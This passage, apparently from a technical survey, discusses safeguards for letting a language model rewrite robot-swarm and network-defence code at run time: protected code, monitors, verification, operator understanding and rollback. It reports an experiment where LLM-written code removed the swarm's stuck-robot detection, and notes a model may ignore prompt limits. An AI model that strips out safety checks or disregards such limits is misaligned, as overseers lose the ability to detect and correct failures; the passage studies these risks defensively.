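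The shadow simulation needs both a target and hard limits, such as a maximum number of customers that a program may block. If it tested candidates only for uptime, a program that blocks every sender would pass.

Running a candidate on live traffic and discarding its output would avoid some of the simulator's errors. But because the candidate doesn't block anyone, the test can't show how the attacker would respond or whether the server would recover.

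### When new code removes a safety check

An experiment in *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich, 2025) shows the risk most clearly. The swarm uses the kind of temporary hierarchy described earlier, led by a robot called the "brain".

The robots started with a program that only moved them forward in a square formation, so they got stuck at the first obstacle. When the brain had made no progress for a set time, it sent DeepSeek R1, a language model, the positions of the robots and obstacles it knew about. The request was very general and ended with "can you check what happened and improve my code?" The brain installed the program it received and sent it to its neighbours, which passed it on.

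In simulation, 34 robots faced 15 obstacles and completed the mission in 17 of 20 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 62% and 97%. In a single hardware demonstration, four ground robots and two flying robots got past two obstacles.

In each of the three failures, the new code had removed the mechanism that let the brain detect when other robots were stuck. The new code may have been good at avoiding obstacles, but without that mechanism, a stuck robot could not prompt another repair. Some robots stayed behind while the rest finished the mission.

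In the published pseudocode, the function that the language model replaces contains the movement rule, the check for a lack of progress, and the instructions for receiving and passing on new programs. A faulty replacement could therefore also prevent the swarm from receiving a correction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that future work should separate fixed code from replaceable code more strictly.

### Protected and replaceable code

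The Simplex architecture is a well-established design for this separation. Like a shield, it pairs an untrusted high-performance controller with a simple safe one, and a monitor selects which one is in control. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), its original purposes included updating controllers safely while a system was running.

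Nesti and colleagues ran the two controllers in separate virtual machines on one computer. The protected machine contained the safe controller and the monitor, and handled the sensors and motors. A fault or cyberattack in the untrusted controller's machine could not alter this code. In tests with a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the monitor switched to the safe controller when the untrusted one behaved dangerously. For the pendulum, the monitor had to switch while the safe controller could still stabilize it. For the rover, the monitor enforced limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. Nesti and colleagues warn that repeated switching can make a system unstable.

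A network defender could use the same separation. The division below is an invented example:

| Protected | Replaceable |
|---|---|
| The rule that calls Alert when Defend fails | The method Defend uses to filter traffic |
| A list of machines that no program may block | The choice of other senders to block |
| The highest and lowest permitted rate limits | The rate limit within that range |
| Monitoring, records and rollback | The program's internal calculations |

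For the swarm, the protected part would contain the check for stuck robots and the code that receives new programs. The language model could then change how the robots avoid obstacles without disabling either.

An instruction in the prompt to leave these parts alone is not enough, because the language model could ignore it. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model that rewrites a robot arm's controller is told to make only targeted changes, but other safeguards work even if it doesn't comply. The surrounding software tests that new code compiles and starts in isolation, returns to the previous working controller if it doesn't, and limits the size of every movement. If the code crashes while running, the arm receives a command of zero. This default is sensible for an arm, but a drone would need a different one because zero thrust would make it fall.

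The laboratory behind the swarm experiment has since built a system with stricter limits on what the language model can change. In *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), a person controls a swarm with hand gestures and describes in ordinary language what each gesture should do. The language model edits the robots' state machines through a list of permitted functions and never commands the robots directly. The software compiles each piece of code before accepting it and saves copies of the state machines.

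These safeguards do not ensure that the code does what the person wants. In 270 benchmark trials, the programs produced the intended behaviour 91.4% of the time. During a live demonstration, an operator stopped the swarm and asked for two new gestures, one to deform the formation vertically and one horizontally. The update took 62 seconds and passed the compiler, but both gestures then produced the same behaviour. The operator noticed the mistake while watching the robots, described it and received a correction to one line of code 25 seconds later.

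### Replacing a program partway through a task

The old program may have started something that the new one has to finish. Suppose the old version of Defend has blocked 30 senders and keeps the list of them in its own memory. If the new version starts with an empty list, it may never unblock them, even if they turn out to be customers.

Flerlage, Wittkopp and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Generation for Controlling Robots*, save the state of a running program so that it can be replaced without restarting the task. When a simulated four-legged robot discovers a new object, for example, their software records the current instruction, the values of the variables and the chain of active functions. A language model receives this record and writes an updated program, which then takes over. The new program can act only through a library of existing functions.

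Two of the three language models completed about 82% of the exploration tasks, while GPT-5-nano, a small model, completed about 46%. Each model attempted every task only three times per environment, in two environments. Some models lost track of what the robot had already visited or ended the search too early, so the new program did not always use the saved state correctly. Flerlage and colleagues leave for future work formal checks of whether a new program is consistent with the task's progress.

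Updates also take time to spread through a swarm. Zhu and colleagues' robots pass new code from neighbour to neighbour, so for a short time some run the old program and others the new one. Even if each program prevents collisions when every robot runs it, a mix of the two may not. For instance, if the old program makes robots pass on the left and the new one makes them pass on the right, two robots meeting head-on could steer into each other. Testing the new program in a swarm where every robot runs it would not reveal this problem.

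### What happens to earlier proofs

A proof about Defend's old code does not apply to its new code, but some proofs about the whole agent remain valid because they do not depend on how Defend works. For example, in the small behaviour tree described earlier, Defend runs only after the record shows a confirmed attack. This stays true for any version of Defend that cannot alter the tree or the record.

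Other properties depend on details that are easy to overlook, such as the status a program returns. The same tree calls Alert when Defend returns Failure. If a new version of Defend kept returning Running after its filters had reached their limit, the tree would continue to run Defend and never call a human. This could happen without any change to the tree, even if the new program had scored well in the shadow simulation.

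Engineers can reduce this risk by writing a specification for the primitive as well as for the whole agent. They might require every version of Defend to leave the backup server alone and to return Failure within three ticks of its filters reaching their limit. If the proof about the tree assumes nothing else about Defend, it still holds for any new version that meets these requirements.

Rechecking can still take too long for an emergency, and Serbinowska and colleagues built BehaVerify mainly for use at design time. Incremental verification can save time by reusing work from earlier checks. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) describes several such methods, some of which save the map of states from the previous version and explore only the parts that the change could affect. This helps most when the change is small, which is another reason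 to limit what a language model may rewrite.

Another option is to verify a pool of programs in advance and allow automatic replacements only from that pool. With three versions for each of four primitives, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A model checker can allow the active versions to change at any time, so that one proof covers every permitted replacement. This can multiply the number of states to explore by up to 81, or by more if the programs have memory. TAPA's pool could work this way, but the proof would not cover a program that the language model writes during an attack.

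Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a method for tracking a system's whole safety argument, which they illustrate with a robot that inspects nuclear storage. After a change, engineers would classify each safety claim as valid, invalid or uncertain, then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, taking into account each claim's importance and the cost of the work. So far they have built only the part that applies before deployment, and the part that handles later changes is still a proposal.

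If engineers cannot finish a proof in time, they can run the new program under a run-time monitor. BehaVerify can generate and verify such monitors. A monitor can detect that a program has broken a rule, but it can prevent harm only if it stops the program early enough and a safe alternative is ready.

### What the operator understands after a change

Logical primitives keep their names when the programs behind them are replaced. This lets the meta-policy keep working without retraining, but it can also make the change harder for an operator to notice. The screen may show "Defend" before and after a replacement, even though the program behind that name now does something different.

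Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for the general problem that users cannot tell how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Hatherley also notes that copies of one system can diverge if different sites update them separately. Two offices using TAPA could end up with different versions of Defend, and an operator who moved between them might not know.

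An update can cause harm even if it improves the system's average performance. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game in which an AI labelled objects as defective or not. Participants could accept the AI's answer or work out the correct one themselves for no pay. Accepting a correct answer earned them 4 cents, but accepting a wrong one cost them 16 cents. With practice, they learned which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

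Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. People and AI together earned more when the update introduced no new kinds of error. When it did, they earned less than with no update, because people kept trusting the AI on objects it used to get right. A new version of Defend could have the same effect. If operators have learned that Defend never interferes with the nightly backup, they may approve its actions at night without checking. They could then approve an action that blocks the backup, even if the new version is better overall.

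People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, some participants watched the old and new policies side by side. They judged updates more accurately when the demonstration used the grid on which the policies' scores differed most. This helped especially when the new policy was worse.

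TAPA could use the same idea. Its shadow simulation could run the old and new programs on the same attacks, find the attack on which they differ most, and show an operator what each would do. Comparing the code also shows exactly which lines changed, which is an advantage over neural networks if someone has time to read it. An operator cannot review a new program in the few seconds TAPA may have to respond, so the permanent limits on replacements need to be in place before an attack starts.

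### Rollback and records

Rostamnia and colleagues call for tools that record each version of a behaviour tree, the reason for each change and the evidence that the new version is acceptable. They also recommend languages for specifying which parts of a mission may change and which must not. TAPA's records already include the reason, the old and new programs, version numbers and the result of the shadow simulation. Hu and colleagues mention the ability to roll back only as an entry in these records and report no test of it.

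Without past records, the score in the formation test fell from 68.9 to 62.4 in the third round. Rolling back to the second round's program would probably have recovered most of the loss. To roll back automatically, the monitoring software must keep comparing the new program's performance with the old one's after the replacement, because conditions may differ from those in the shadow simulation.

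Restoring the old code doesn't undo what the new code has done. One practitioner told Rostamnia and colleagues that in the real world "you cannot really undo all the actions". A defender can unblock a customer but can't recover the orders lost in the meantime. By the time a swarm reloads its old program, some of its robots may have fallen behind. The old program may also be a poor fallback, since its failure was the reason for replacing it. An agent therefore needs a third program, simple and unchanging, that engineers have verified in advance, such as one that calls a human or makes the agent land.
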